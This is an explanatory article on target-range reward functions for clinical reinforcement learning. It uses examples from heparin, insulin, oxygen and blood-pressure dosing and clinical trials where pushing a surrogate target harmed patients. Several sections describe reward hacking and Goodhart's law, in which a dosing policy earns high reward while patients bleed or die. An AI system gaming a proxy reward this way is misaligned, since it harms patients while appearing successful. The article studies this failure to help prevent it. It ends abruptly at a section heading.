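# Target-range reward functions in medicine: how they are designed, how they are gamed, and how to test them

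## What a target-range reward is and why medicine uses one

A target-range reward is a scoring rule for a computer system that learns to make treatment decisions. The score is near its maximum while a clinical measurement, such as clotting time or blood glucose, stays within a chosen range, and it drops when the measurement leaves that range. The system searches for the way of treating patients that earns the highest total score. Researchers have written such rewards for blood thinners, insulin, anaemia drugs, tube feeding and breathing machines, so far mostly in work on stored records and simulated patients. Because the score tracks one measurement and a patient's welfare depends on much more, a system can score well while its patients do badly.

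### One patient on heparin

Heparin slows blood clotting, and hospitals give it intravenously to people who have a dangerous clot or are likely to form one. Too low a dose can let clots form or grow, while too high a dose can cause bleeding. The right dose differs from person to person, so clinicians usually start with one based on body weight and then adjust it using the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), a blood test that measures how many seconds a sample takes to clot. A result arrives every four to six hours, and after each one a clinician raises, lowers or maintains the dose.

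In *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016) showed the record of one intensive-care patient whose heparin dosing went wrong. The aPTT at six hours showed that the opening dose was too high. The problem worsened until hour 15, when the clinician stopped the heparin for an hour, ran it at an average rate for three hours and then stopped it again. By hour 22 the aPTT had fallen too low, and the patient's risk had shifted from bleeding to clots. In *A data-driven approach to optimized medication dosing*, Ghassemi, Richter and colleagues (2014) studied 1,511 heparin patients and found that the first aPTT was often outside the target range even when the dose followed the hospital's guideline, so the clinician was not necessarily careless.

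Both studies used an aPTT range of 60 to 100 seconds, which came from the guidelines of one Boston hospital. Ghassemi and colleagues did not claim that it was better than other hospitals' ranges. Nemati and colleagues turned the range into a reward that a computer can maximise by giving every reading a score close to +1 inside the range and close to −1 outside it, with a smooth but steep change at each edge (the exact curve is a difference of two logistic functions). The range needs an upper edge as well as a lower one because an aPTT that is too high is also harmful, and a reward that kept rising with the aPTT would train the system to overdose people.

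### From a score to a dosing rule

That score is called the *reward*, and *reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a system to choose actions that maximise the reward it collects over time. Here the action is a heparin dose, which Nemati and colleagues sorted into six levels. The system chooses a dose based on the patient's *state*, which includes recent aPTT results, heparin already given, blood pressure, platelet count and age. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. A ward's printed heparin protocol is also a policy, but a much simpler one.

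A reward judges a single step, but a dose given now also affects the readings that come later. The quantity the system maximises is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a course of treatment, usually with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a made-up patient's first four readings are 130, 110, 85 and 50 seconds, which earn rewards of about −1, −1, +1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.73, or about −1.8. A second patient starts on a lower dose and has readings of 55, 70, 80 and 75 seconds, for a return of about +1.4. Both patients missed the range at the first test and got the same first reward, so only the return distinguishes the two opening doses.

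A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much later outcomes count. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* set γ at 0.99 so that a late death would count nearly as much as an early one. The system made a decision every two hours, so a reward one week away still carries about 43% of the weight of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, it would carry about one part in 7,000.

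A chess program can learn a good policy by playing millions of games and losing many of them, but an algorithm can't learn heparin dosing by experimenting on patients. In their paper on *DeepEN*, a system for tube feeding in intensive care, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such experiments infeasible and unethical. Medical systems therefore mostly use *offline RL*, which learns only from past records. Nemati and colleagues had records of 4,470 patients, with up to 48 hours of treatment each. Doctors had given different doses to patients in similar states, and the algorithm compared what followed.

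The records don't show what would have happened at a dose that nobody gave. Lim, Park and Lee (2024), in *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies*, explain that the algorithm tends to overestimate the value of unfamiliar choices, and that the errors build up because each estimate feeds into the next. An offline system can't correct these errors by trying the dose, so they let the policy choose only among doses that a clinician might plausibly have given in that state. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, similarly limited a policy for breathing machines to the 1,870 combinations of settings that appeared in their data, out of 26,880 possible ones. Such limits probably also help when a reward is badly written, because a policy that stays close to what doctors did has fewer ways to exploit it.

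Nemati and colleagues reported that the average return across all their recorded patients was negative, while patients whose doses came closest to the system's advice could expect a positive reward after a few adjustments. The result is encouraging, but the comparison measured only the reward and did not count clots or bleeds.

### Where designers have used such rewards

Lim and colleagues used the same heparin reward formula eight years later and described it as widely adopted. For warfarin, a blood thinner taken as a tablet, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) gave +1 for each day on which the patient's INR (international normalized ratio, the clotting test for that drug) was between 2 and 3, and 0 for any other day. *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning*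 (Escandell-Montero, Chermisi and colleagues, 2014) rewarded the policy for keeping haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red blood cells, near the middle of a narrow range. In simulated patients, the learned policy raised the proportion within range by 27.6% over a standard protocol.

| Treatment | Measurement | Target range | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin | aPTT | 60–100 seconds | Nemati and colleagues |
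| Warfarin | INR | 2–3 | Petch and colleagues |
| Anaemia drugs in dialysis | Haemoglobin | 11–12 g/dL | Escandell-Montero and colleagues |
| Tube feeding | Glucose | 100–180 mg/dL | Tan and colleagues |
| Tube feeding | Sodium | 135–145 mmol/L | Tan and colleagues |
| Mechanical ventilation | Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | Yousuf and colleagues |
| Mechanical ventilation | Mean arterial blood pressure | 60–109 mmHg | Yousuf and colleagues |

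Blood pressure is usually one of several terms in a reward. The ventilation reward of Yousuf and colleagues scores seven measurements, including blood pressure, and *medDreamer* (2025) pairs blood pressure with oxygen saturation. The other large field is insulin dosing, where the usual glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Trials in this field are still small. For example, the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) lists one with 20 participants and no control group.

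### Why reward a lab value and not survival

An aPTT of 80 seconds matters to patients only as a means of surviving without a stroke or a serious bleed. The obvious reward would score those outcomes directly, and some designers have tried this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose reward was +10 if the patient survived, −10 if the patient died and zero at every earlier step. About 13% of those patients died, so the training data contained many examples of both outcomes.

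Survival is a weak signal of how well heparin was dosed. Ifergan, Loutati and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of time in therapeutic range (TTR) within the first 72 h*, followed 203 people in Jerusalem who were receiving heparin for clots in the lungs. Nine died within 30 days. A survival reward would have given the other 194 the same score, however well their doctors had dosed them. The score would also have come weeks after the dosing decisions, without showing which doses had helped or harmed, which RL researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. The same patients had between one and 17 aPTT tests each in their first three days, and each result reflects the doses given just before it. The warfarin data contain even more measurements per patient. Petch and colleagues had 892,333 pairs of a dose and the INR that followed, from 28,232 patients, or more than 30 per person.

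Deaths also have many causes besides the dose. In the Jerusalem study, age, cancer and a low level of the blood protein albumin predicted who would die within a year. Yousuf and colleagues argue that mortality is also a poor measure of how well someone set a ventilator, because it depends heavily on the underlying disease and the patient's other conditions. *Smart Imitator*, a study of learning from imperfect clinical decisions, reports that the survival signal comes late relative to the treatment decisions in sepsis, and hardly at all in diabetes, where treatment lasts for years.

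Many designers now combine survival and physiology rewards. *medR* (2026) describes three kinds of reward as standard in clinical RL: survival only, step-by-step physiology only, and a weighted mix, which it considers the best of the hand-made designs. The sepsis system in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (May 2026) uses such a mix, with 15 points for survival, minus 15 for death, and small rewards along the way for changes in organ function and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation.

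The argument for lab values has a weakness. If survival is a noisy guide to dosing because the dose has only a modest effect on it, then a lab reward replaces a weak signal about the outcome that matters with a strong signal about a related measurement. Whether that is an improvement depends on how closely the lab value and survival are linked.

### Surrogates, proxies and reward hacking

In medicine, such a stand-in is called a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that matters to the patient, such as death, stroke or bleeding. The aPTT and the INR are surrogates. In RL, the *proxy reward* is the one the system actually optimises, and the *true reward* is what the designer wants, or the measure used to represent it in an experiment. For the heparin patient, the proxy is the score for an aPTT between 60 and 100 seconds, and the true reward is something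 like survival without a clot or a bleed.

Some surrogates have better support than others. In the warfarin trials, Petch and colleagues found that clinics whose dosing agreed more often with their algorithm had both more time in range and fewer bad outcomes: for each 10% rise in agreement, strokes, other dislodged clots and major bleeds together fell by 11%. That is an association between clinics and not an experiment, and a simple rule-based algorithm did about as well, but it points the right way. The evidence for heparin is weaker. Ifergan and colleagues found that patients who died within 30 days had spent 9.5% of the time in range on average, against 25.3% for the survivors. Once the analysis of one-year deaths allowed for age, albumin and cancer, time in range no longer predicted death to a statistically significant degree. With so few deaths the study could easily have missed a real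 effect. Still, it offers thin support for a reward built on nothing but time in range. (For some other treatments, trials have found that pushing patients to a target did them harm.)

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* describes it as collecting reward by "physically nonsensical means". That description fits a simulator with a bug, but on a ward reward hacking could look ordinary, and it requires no intention to cheat. If a patient starts to bleed from a surgical wound while the aPTT is 80 seconds, the reward is still about +1 because it doesn't account for bleeding, so it gives a policy no incentive to stop the infusion.

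### Goodhart's law in four forms

The general version of this problem is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. People now usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. Later work such as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points out that the 2018 paper did not fully formalise the problem, but the four cases remain a useful checklist, and heparin can illustrate all of them.

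In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. The aPTT varies with the laboratory's chemicals and methods and with inflammation or liver trouble in the patient, so the policy with the most in-range readings probably owes part of its lead to favorable measurement errors. If these errors vary between policies as much as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve, a policy that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better. The top-scoring policy is still the best choice available, so this form of Goodhart's law is fairly mild. It can become more serious if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more likely than extreme values of the goal itself, the very highest scores can go with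 worse true results.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. A target range prevents the crudest version of this, since a policy gains nothing by driving the aPTT ever higher, but it doesn't limit the dose. Some critically ill patients are resistant to heparin, and a policy that targets 60 seconds may reach it only with doses far above those in the records. Nobody knows whether an aPTT of 60 seconds is still safe at those doses.

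In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal move together without the measure causing the goal, so forcing the measure does not change the goal. Ifergan and colleagues themselves note that patients who reach the range quickly may do better because they were less ill to begin with, and less ill patients are easier to bring into range. If so, pushing a very sick patient's aPTT to 80 seconds will not give that patient the prospects of a less ill one.

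In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims learns what the measure is and manipulates it. Suppose a hospital ranks its wards by the share of aPTT results in range. A ward could improve its rank by retesting stable patients and delaying tests for those it expects to be out of range. A dosing system isn't ranked, but it may well learn from that ward's skewed records.

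## Choosing the measurement and the limits of its range

The designer of a target-range reward first picks a measurement and two limits for it. This choice assumes that moving the measurement into the range helps the patient, and training never tests that assumption. A policy trained to keep the aPTT between 60 and 100 seconds learns which doses produce those readings, but not whether the readings benefit patients. That requires other evidence, preferably from trials that randomly assigned patients to different targets and then counted deaths, strokes and other outcomes that patients notice. In several of those trials, patients assigned to the more ambitious target did no better, and in some, more of them died.

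### Why patient records can't settle the question

A lab value can be normal because the patient is well or because a drug forced it into range. Causal Goodhart arises because records mix the two cases. In a made-up group of 1,000 heart patients, half have sturdy hearts and half have frail ones. Over a year, 2% of the sturdy group and 10% of the frail group die. A measurement with no effect of its own on survival is in its normal range in 80% of the sturdy patients and 20% of the frail ones.

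The patients in range are then 400 sturdy and 100 frail, of whom 18 die, or 3.6%. The patients out of range are 100 sturdy and 400 frail, of whom 42 die, or 8.4%. In these records, a normal value goes with less than half the risk of death. Now suppose a drug brings all 1,000 patients into range. Their hearts are no stronger than before, so 60 of them still die, and the death rate is 6% rather than the 3.6% recorded for patients in range. If the drug itself kills another 2%, deaths rise to 80 while every patient earns the maximum reward.

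The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(death | in range) is the risk among patients whose value happens to be in range, and P(death | do(in range)) is the risk when someone intervenes to put it there. In the example the two are 3.6% and 6%. A rough way to write what a treatment does is:

effect on the patient = (change in the measurement × benefit per unit of change) + everything else the treatment does

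A target-range reward depends only on the measurement. The designer assumes that the benefit per unit is real and that "everything else" is small.

Offline RL does not remove the problem. With good records, an algorithm can adjust for how ill patients were when it estimates a dose's effect on the aPTT. But the designer wrote an assumption about how the aPTT relates to patients' welfare into the reward, and more data on doses and aPTT readings cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong.

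### Trials in which pursuing the target did harm

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s it therefore seemed reasonable to suppress the extra beats with drugs. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) describes a test of this idea. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and checked the results with a portable heart monitor. They then randomly assigned only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had subsided to either a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already reduced the extra beats in every patient who was randomized.

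The investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after patients had taken them for ten months on average. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients taking them died this way, against 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks that patients survived were equally common in both groups, so a reward that also penalised those complications would still have favoured the drugs. The third drug, moricizine, failed in a follow-up trial, in which too many patients died in the first two weeks.

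CAST also shows how badly records could have misled a designer. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer rhythm-related deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. After adjusting for differences such as earlier heart attacks and heart failure, they still had about a third fewer. A designer comparing the two groups would have concluded that suppression saves lives, when it was mostly a sign that a patient already had a better outlook.

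The ACCORD trial adds a complication, because its harm fell on patients who missed the target. It tested targets for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the investigators assigned more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes and other heart risks to a target below 6.0% or one between 7.0% and 7.9%. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, the trial paper, reports 257 deaths in the low-target group and 203 in the other, a 22% higher death rate in the low-target group. The low-target group had 352 major cardiovascular events and the other had 371, a difference that chance could explain.

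A later analysis found the excess deaths only among low-target patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, and it traced few of the deaths to low blood sugar. Within the low-target group, lower readings were therefore associated with better survival, even though choosing the low target made survival worse. A reward computed from readings would not reflect this harm, because it scores the HbA1c level a patient reaches and ignores the treatment used to reach it.

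A similar reversal occurred in intensive care. A 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that holding glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL reduced deaths among mostly surgical patients, but the same centre did not replicate the benefit in medical patients in 2006, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE-SUGAR*. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, which assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to either a range of 81 to 108 mg/dL or an upper limit of 180 mg/dL. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

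Tight control's poor results in NICE-SUGAR could reflect how well staff carried it out. The tight-control group averaged 115 mg/dL, above the top of its target range, and a learned policy might hold patients at 95 without the dangerous lows. *Hypoglycemia and Risk of Death in Critically Ill Patients* (2012), a follow-up by the NICE-SUGAR investigators, examined low blood sugar and death and cautioned that the data could not prove that one caused the other. A later trial by Gunst and colleagues (2023) comes close to testing whether better control would help. It used a computer algorithm to keep glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL in a trial of 9,230 intensive-care patients, and severe low blood sugar was rare (1.0%, against 0.7% with looser control). Deaths within 90 days were 10.5% with tight control and 10.1% with looser control, so better control seems to have removed the harm without producing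 a benefit.

Higher haemoglobin targets did harm in two trials of people with kidney disease, who often have too few red blood cells. In the CHOIR trial, Singh and colleagues (2006) gave 1,432 patients epoetin, a drug that increases red blood cell production, and aimed for a haemoglobin of either 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL. In the higher-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group. In TREAT, Pfeffer and colleagues (2009) assigned 4,038 patients who also had diabetes to either a similar drug with a target of 13 g/dL or a placebo, with the drug given to the placebo group only if haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. The two groups had similar numbers of deaths and cardiovascular events overall, but 101 patients on the drug had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo.

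The 11 to 12 g/dL range that Escandell-Montero and colleagues rewarded lies safely below the targets that did harm. Its lower limit has less behind it. TREAT's placebo patients often sat below 11 and did no worse on the main outcomes, although they were not on dialysis and Escandell-Montero's simulated patients were. (Haemoglobin also became one of the numbers by which Medicare set payments to American dialysis clinics.)

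### Blood pressure and oxygen in recent trials

Designers of intensive-care rewards often include blood pressure, and the newest large trial found more deaths with a higher target. The patients had septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low and doctors raise it with drugs called vasopressors. Some had argued that older people need a higher target because many are used to high blood pressure. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) assigned 518 patients aged 65 or over in 29 Japanese hospitals to a mean pressure of 80–85 or 65–70 mmHg. By 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group. The higher target did not benefit patients with known chronic hypertension either.

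The high-target patients had received much more medication, with a median of 15.6 mg of norepinephrine over three days against 9.6 mg, and nearly three times as much vasopressin. The extra medication is a plausible cause of the harm, though the trial can't separate its effect from that of the pressure itself. The investigators also stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a difference. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025) notes that SEPSISPAM, an earlier trial of the same two targets, found no difference in deaths. Still, the result shows a weakness of wide ranges. Yousuf and colleagues' ventilation reward treats any mean pressure from 60 to 109 mmHg as on target. Both targets in the Japanese trial were inside that range, so a vasopressor reward with the same range would not have favored the arm with fewer deaths.

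For oxygen, recent trials have mostly found that the target makes little difference. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, compared usual care with a target oxygen saturation of 88–92% in 16,500 patients on ventilators in the United Kingdom. Saturation is the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which a clip on the finger can estimate. Deaths by 90 days were similar, at 35.4% with the target and 34.9% under usual care. In the sample monitored hour by hour, patients with the target spent an average of 62.6 hours inside the range, against 27.2 hours under usual care. A reward for time in range would therefore have been much higher with the target, even though deaths were no lower.

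Hodgson, Mackle and colleagues reported a similar result in June 2026 in *Conservative Oxygen for Unresponsive Patients after Cardiac Arrest*. In their trial of 1,840 participants, 38.2% of patients given restricted oxygen survived with good function, against 39.7% of those treated more liberally. The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which helped to lead the trial, notes in *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* that animal experiments and observational studies had suggested that restricting oxygen would help.

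In August 2026, the University of Colorado's medical campus announced that an automated system had improved oxygen delivery in hospital patients, as measured by time in the target range (CU Anschutz, 2026). This is good evidence that the system can control oxygen, but it doesn't establish that patients are better off, and the British trial gives a reason not to assume they are.

### Targets that earned their place

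Other targets have held up well. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT, 1993), investigators assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to ordinary care or to intensive insulin treatment aimed at near-normal glucose. Over an average of six and a half years, HbA1c was about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the ordinary-care group. Among patients who began with healthy eyes, intensive treatment cut the risk of diabetic eye disease by 76%. It also made severe low blood sugar about three times as common, a harm most people would probably accept to protect their sight. Long-term follow-up also found less cardiovascular disease in the intensive group, according to Wiki Journal Club.

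ACCORD and the DCCT both lowered HbA1c and got opposite results, so "low HbA1c is good" is too crude to build into a reward. The DCCT's participants were mostly in their twenties and had decades to benefit. Their insulin also replaced a hormone their bodies had stopped making. ACCORD's participants were around 60, already at high risk of heart disease, and often needed several drugs at once to approach a target lower than the level the DCCT group typically reached.

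The INR range of 2 to 3 for warfarin also rests on trials that compared targets directly. The third Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation trial (1996) assigned 1,044 people with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke to an INR of 2 to 3, or to a low fixed dose of warfarin plus aspirin that left the INR at about 1.2 to 1.5. Strokes and other dislodged clots occurred at 1.9% a year with the INR at 2 to 3 and 7.9% a year with the low fixed dose plus aspirin. Kearon and colleagues (2003) studied 738 people who had already had a clot in a vein and found that new clots were more common at an INR of 1.5 to 1.9 than at 2 to 3, while bleeding was no less common. Evidence for the upper limit comes mainly from observational studies, in which bleeding inside the skull becomes much more common somewhere between an INR of 3.5 and 4.

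HealthDay's *Intensive BP Lowering Reduces Recurrent Stroke After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) describes an analysis by Xia Wang and colleagues that pooled trials in people who had survived a bleed in the brain. HospiMedica's *Intensive Blood Pressure Management Reduces Recurrent Stroke After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that more intensive treatment lowered average systolic pressure (the upper of the two usual numbers) to 127 mmHg, compared with 138 mmHg in the comparison group, and that 6.5% of patients had another stroke, compared with 10.4%. The analysis included trials of fixed drug doses as well as trials of targets, so it is stronger evidence for lowering pressure than for any exact target range.

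These cases probably differ from CAST in how much of the drug's effect works through what is measured. Warfarin prevents clots and causes bleeds by weakening the clotting process, and the INR measures that weakening. The statistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a formal test in 1989. A surrogate is fully valid for a treatment if, once the surrogate's value is known, knowing whether the patient was treated adds no information about the outcome. The surrogate fails badly for encainide, since among patients with equally few abnormal beats on their heart traces, those taking the drug were more likely to die. Few surrogates pass the test perfectly, so statisticians also check across many trials whether the treatments that moved the surrogate most also helped patients most. Both methods validate a surrogate only for a particular treatment and kind of patient, so HbA1c's success with insulin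 in type 1 diabetes doesn't make it valid for every glucose drug.

### Where the limits come from

Even with a sound measurement, designers must choose a lower and an upper limit, and the sources of these limits vary. Many clinicians aim for an aPTT of 1.5 to 2.5 times its normal or baseline value, a rule that dates back to a 1972 observational study. Ghassemi and colleagues write that the best range for heparin is a matter of significant controversy. Even their Boston hospital used a second range, 50 to 80 seconds, for acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

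| Rule | Range in seconds | A reading of 55 | A reading of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital, general | 60–100 | Too low | In range |
| Boston hospital, acute coronary syndromes | 50–80 | In range | Too high |
| 1.5–2.5 times a normal value of 40 | 60–100 | Too low | In range |
| 1.5–2.5 times a normal value of 30 | 45–75 | In range | Too high |

Under a reward like that of Nemati and colleagues, the same reading could earn close to +1 or close to −1, depending on which row applies. The coronary rule matters in practice because 21.3% of Ghassemi's patients had an acute coronary syndrome as their main diagnosis. The researchers could not reliably tell from the database why many patients were receiving heparin, so a designer working from the same records would struggle to give each patient the right range.

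For oxygen, the usual lower limit of 90% comes from physiology. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025) explain in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* that it marks the start of the steep part of the curve relating oxygen pressure to saturation, below which a small drop in pressure causes a large drop in saturation. That is a sensible reason to keep saturation above 90%, though no randomised trial has shown that giving oxygen at that point helps. For the glucose limits in NICE-SUGAR, Finfer and colleagues took the tight range from earlier trials and the looser limit, which turned out to be safer, from surveys of what doctors in Australia, New Zealand and Canada already did.

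Turning a trial's target into a reward can also change its meaning. NICE-SUGAR's looser arm tested a rule for when to give insulin. Staff started it above 180 mg/dL and reduced and then stopped it below 144. A patient who drifted down to 110 without insulin was doing fine. If a designer reads those thresholds as a target range for glucose of 144 to 180, that patient loses points, and a policy could recover them by letting the glucose rise.

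The British oxygen trial had the same feature. Staff could switch off the upper alarm once a patient was breathing ordinary air, because there was no extra oxygen left to remove. Patients in the restricted group spent an average of 39.7 hours above the range while breathing ordinary air, a sign that their lungs were recovering. A symmetric reward for 88–92% would have scored those hours as failures. One fix is to penalise a high value only while the patient is receiving the treatment that raises it.

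The upper and lower limits of a range usually differ in how well the evidence supports them and in how much harm results from crossing them. These differences affect how steeply the reward should fall at each limit.

### Whether one range suits every patient

A target range chosen for its average effect can be wrong for nearly every patient. *Intensive Ambulance-Delivered Blood Pressure Reduction in Hyperacute Stroke* (2024) reports a trial in which paramedics in China lowered blood pressure in people with a suspected stroke before a scan could show whether the cause was a bleed or a blocked artery. Overall, the treatment made no difference. It reduced the odds of a poor recovery by about a quarter among patients with a bleed, but raised them by about 30% among those with a blockage. A policy whose state did not include the type of stroke would have had to treat both groups the same way.

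That example supports using separate ranges, and researchers have begun to test them. After surgeons remove a clot from a brain artery, doctors must decide how far to lower the patient's blood pressure. The George Institute for Global Health's *Large stroke trial finds intensive blood pressure lowering after clot removal worsens recovery* reports that intensive lowering left more people disabled in an earlier trial. In the HOPE trial, doctors instead set the range by how completely blood flow had returned, using 100–140 mmHg after near-complete return and 140–160 mmHg after partial return. TCTMD's *HOPE Supports Tailored Approach to BP After Stroke Thrombectomy* (2026) reports that 60.0% of these patients were living independently after 90 days, compared with 46.7% of patients kept below 180 mmHg.

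The HOPE trial is a weaker test of tailoring than it appears, because only about 10% of its 440 participants had partial return of flow, and their blood pressure barely differed between the two arms. The benefit must have come mostly from using the lower range in everyone else, although earlier trials had found similar treatment useless or harmful. Eva Mistry, who led one of those trials, called HOPE an outlier. Funding also ran out before HOPE reached its planned size.

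Cardiac Rhythm News' *Intensive BP lowering fails to achieve significant reduction of major cardiovascular events* (2026) reports that, in 1,676 people with an irregular heartbeat, a home systolic target below 120 mmHg was no better overall than one below 135. People given the lower target had fewer hospital stays for heart failure (104 against 137) but more strokes (70 against 54) and more heart attacks (16 against 4). Younger patients and men seemed to benefit from the lower target. The right limit may depend partly on which of these events a patient most wants to avoid, and a lab value doesn't measure that preference.

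Designers should be wary of setting a different target for a patient group on the basis of small studies. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a review of randomised trials, suggested that lower oxygen targets might help after cardiac arrest, but the 1,840-patient trial by Hodgson and colleagues then found no benefit in that group. The Japanese blood-pressure trial also did not support a higher target for people with hypertension. *Precision Oxygen Therapy in the Intensive Care Unit* notes that a neutral average can hide differences between individuals, but an average can also be neutral because the target hardly matters. Mega-ROX, which has enrolled 40,000 patients according to MRINZ, may help to distinguish these explanations for oxygen, with separate sub-studies for sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest.

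A practical compromise for a learned policy is to set different ranges where trials or well-founded guidelines support them (people with a mechanical mitral valve, for instance, usually need an INR of 2.5 to 3.5) and use one range for everybody else. If the algorithm instead learned each patient's best range from records, it would tend to pick whatever values healthier patients already have, which is the same problem as with the sturdy and frail hearts.

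### What the aPTT misses

It is also unclear whether the aPTT is the right test for heparin, because doctors can't read the amount of active heparin in the blood directly from it. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) treats the heparin concentration as a hidden quantity and the aPTT as a noisy sign of it, with separate settings for each patient. The body usually clears half a dose in 60 to 90 minutes, but this can range from 30 minutes to two and a half hours. In simulations of 25 patients, the method kept the aPTT in range for 87.7% of the time, against 55.6% for a standard weight-based protocol. The score was still time in the aPTT range, so the method handles noise in the test better than it handles a misleading test.

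The main alternative is the *anti-Xa assay*. Heparin works by strengthening antithrombin, a protein that blocks several clotting factors, including factor Xa. The laboratory adds factor Xa to a sample of the patient's plasma and measures how much stays active. Lower remaining activity indicates a stronger heparin effect. The usual target range is 0.3 to 0.7 units per millilitre.

The two tests can disagree in ways that would mislead a dosing policy. Severe inflammation raises factor VIII, a clotting protein, which shortens the aPTT even when the blood contains plenty of heparin. A policy rewarded on the aPTT would keep increasing the dose. Levine and colleagues (1994) studied 131 patients with clots who seemed to need unusually large doses, and randomly assigned them to dosing by one test or the other. Patients dosed by anti-Xa received less heparin and had no significant increase in new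 clots. The opposite error occurs with *lupus anticoagulant*, an antibody that lengthens the aPTT in the test tube but makes clots in the body more likely. A patient with this antibody could have an aPTT of 80 seconds and a reward of +1 with very little heparin in the blood.

Switching to anti-Xa would fix these cases but introduce other errors. Recent doses of apixaban or rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners that also block factor Xa, raise the result and make the patient's heparin level look higher than it is. The assay also measures only heparin's activity, not the rest of the clotting system. A patient with liver failure may lack clotting factors and bleed easily at an anti-Xa level of 0.5, and the aPTT can detect that risk. Price and colleagues (2013) found that patients whose aPTT was repeatedly high for their anti-Xa level had more major bleeding and more deaths than patients whose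 results agreed. Disagreement between the tests therefore seems to be informative, and a designer who has both results could include both in the patient's state.

Laboratories often relate the two tests by finding which aPTT readings, with their own chemicals, correspond to 0.3 to 0.7 units of anti-Xa activity. The matching aPTT range differs between laboratories and can change with a new batch of chemicals, so a policy trained to target 60 to 100 seconds in Boston may be targeting a different amount of heparin elsewhere. Anti-Xa levels are more comparable between laboratories. But the 0.3 to 0.7 range was itself derived from the old aPTT rule, so using it measures heparin more cleanly but adds no new proof that this level is best for patients.

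### Questions to answer before accepting a range

A designer can put most of this to use by writing down answers to a few questions before any training starts:

- Which randomised trial compared this target with another one, and what happened to deaths and other outcomes that patients notice?
- Did the trial use the same drug, at similar doses, in the same kind of patient? For how long did it follow them?
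- What evidence supports the lower limit, and what supports the upper one?
- Is a patient who is outside the range without any treatment in danger, or just well?
- Which patients need a different range, and do the records identify them?
- Would another hospital's laboratory report the same number for the same blood?
- What else can push the measurement into the range while the patient gets worse?

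The answers mostly count against an aPTT range of 60 to 100 seconds. The range comes from a local guideline, coronary patients at the same hospital had a different one, and the number of seconds depends on the laboratory. Clinicians use such ranges anyway because they need some guide to dosing, and they can override the range, which a policy can't do unless its designer provides for it. The answers are much better for an INR range of 2 to 3, at least for people with an irregular heartbeat or a previous clot in a vein. For tight glucose control in intensive care, the answer to the first question is enough to reject the range.

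## Writing the function: shape, slope and units

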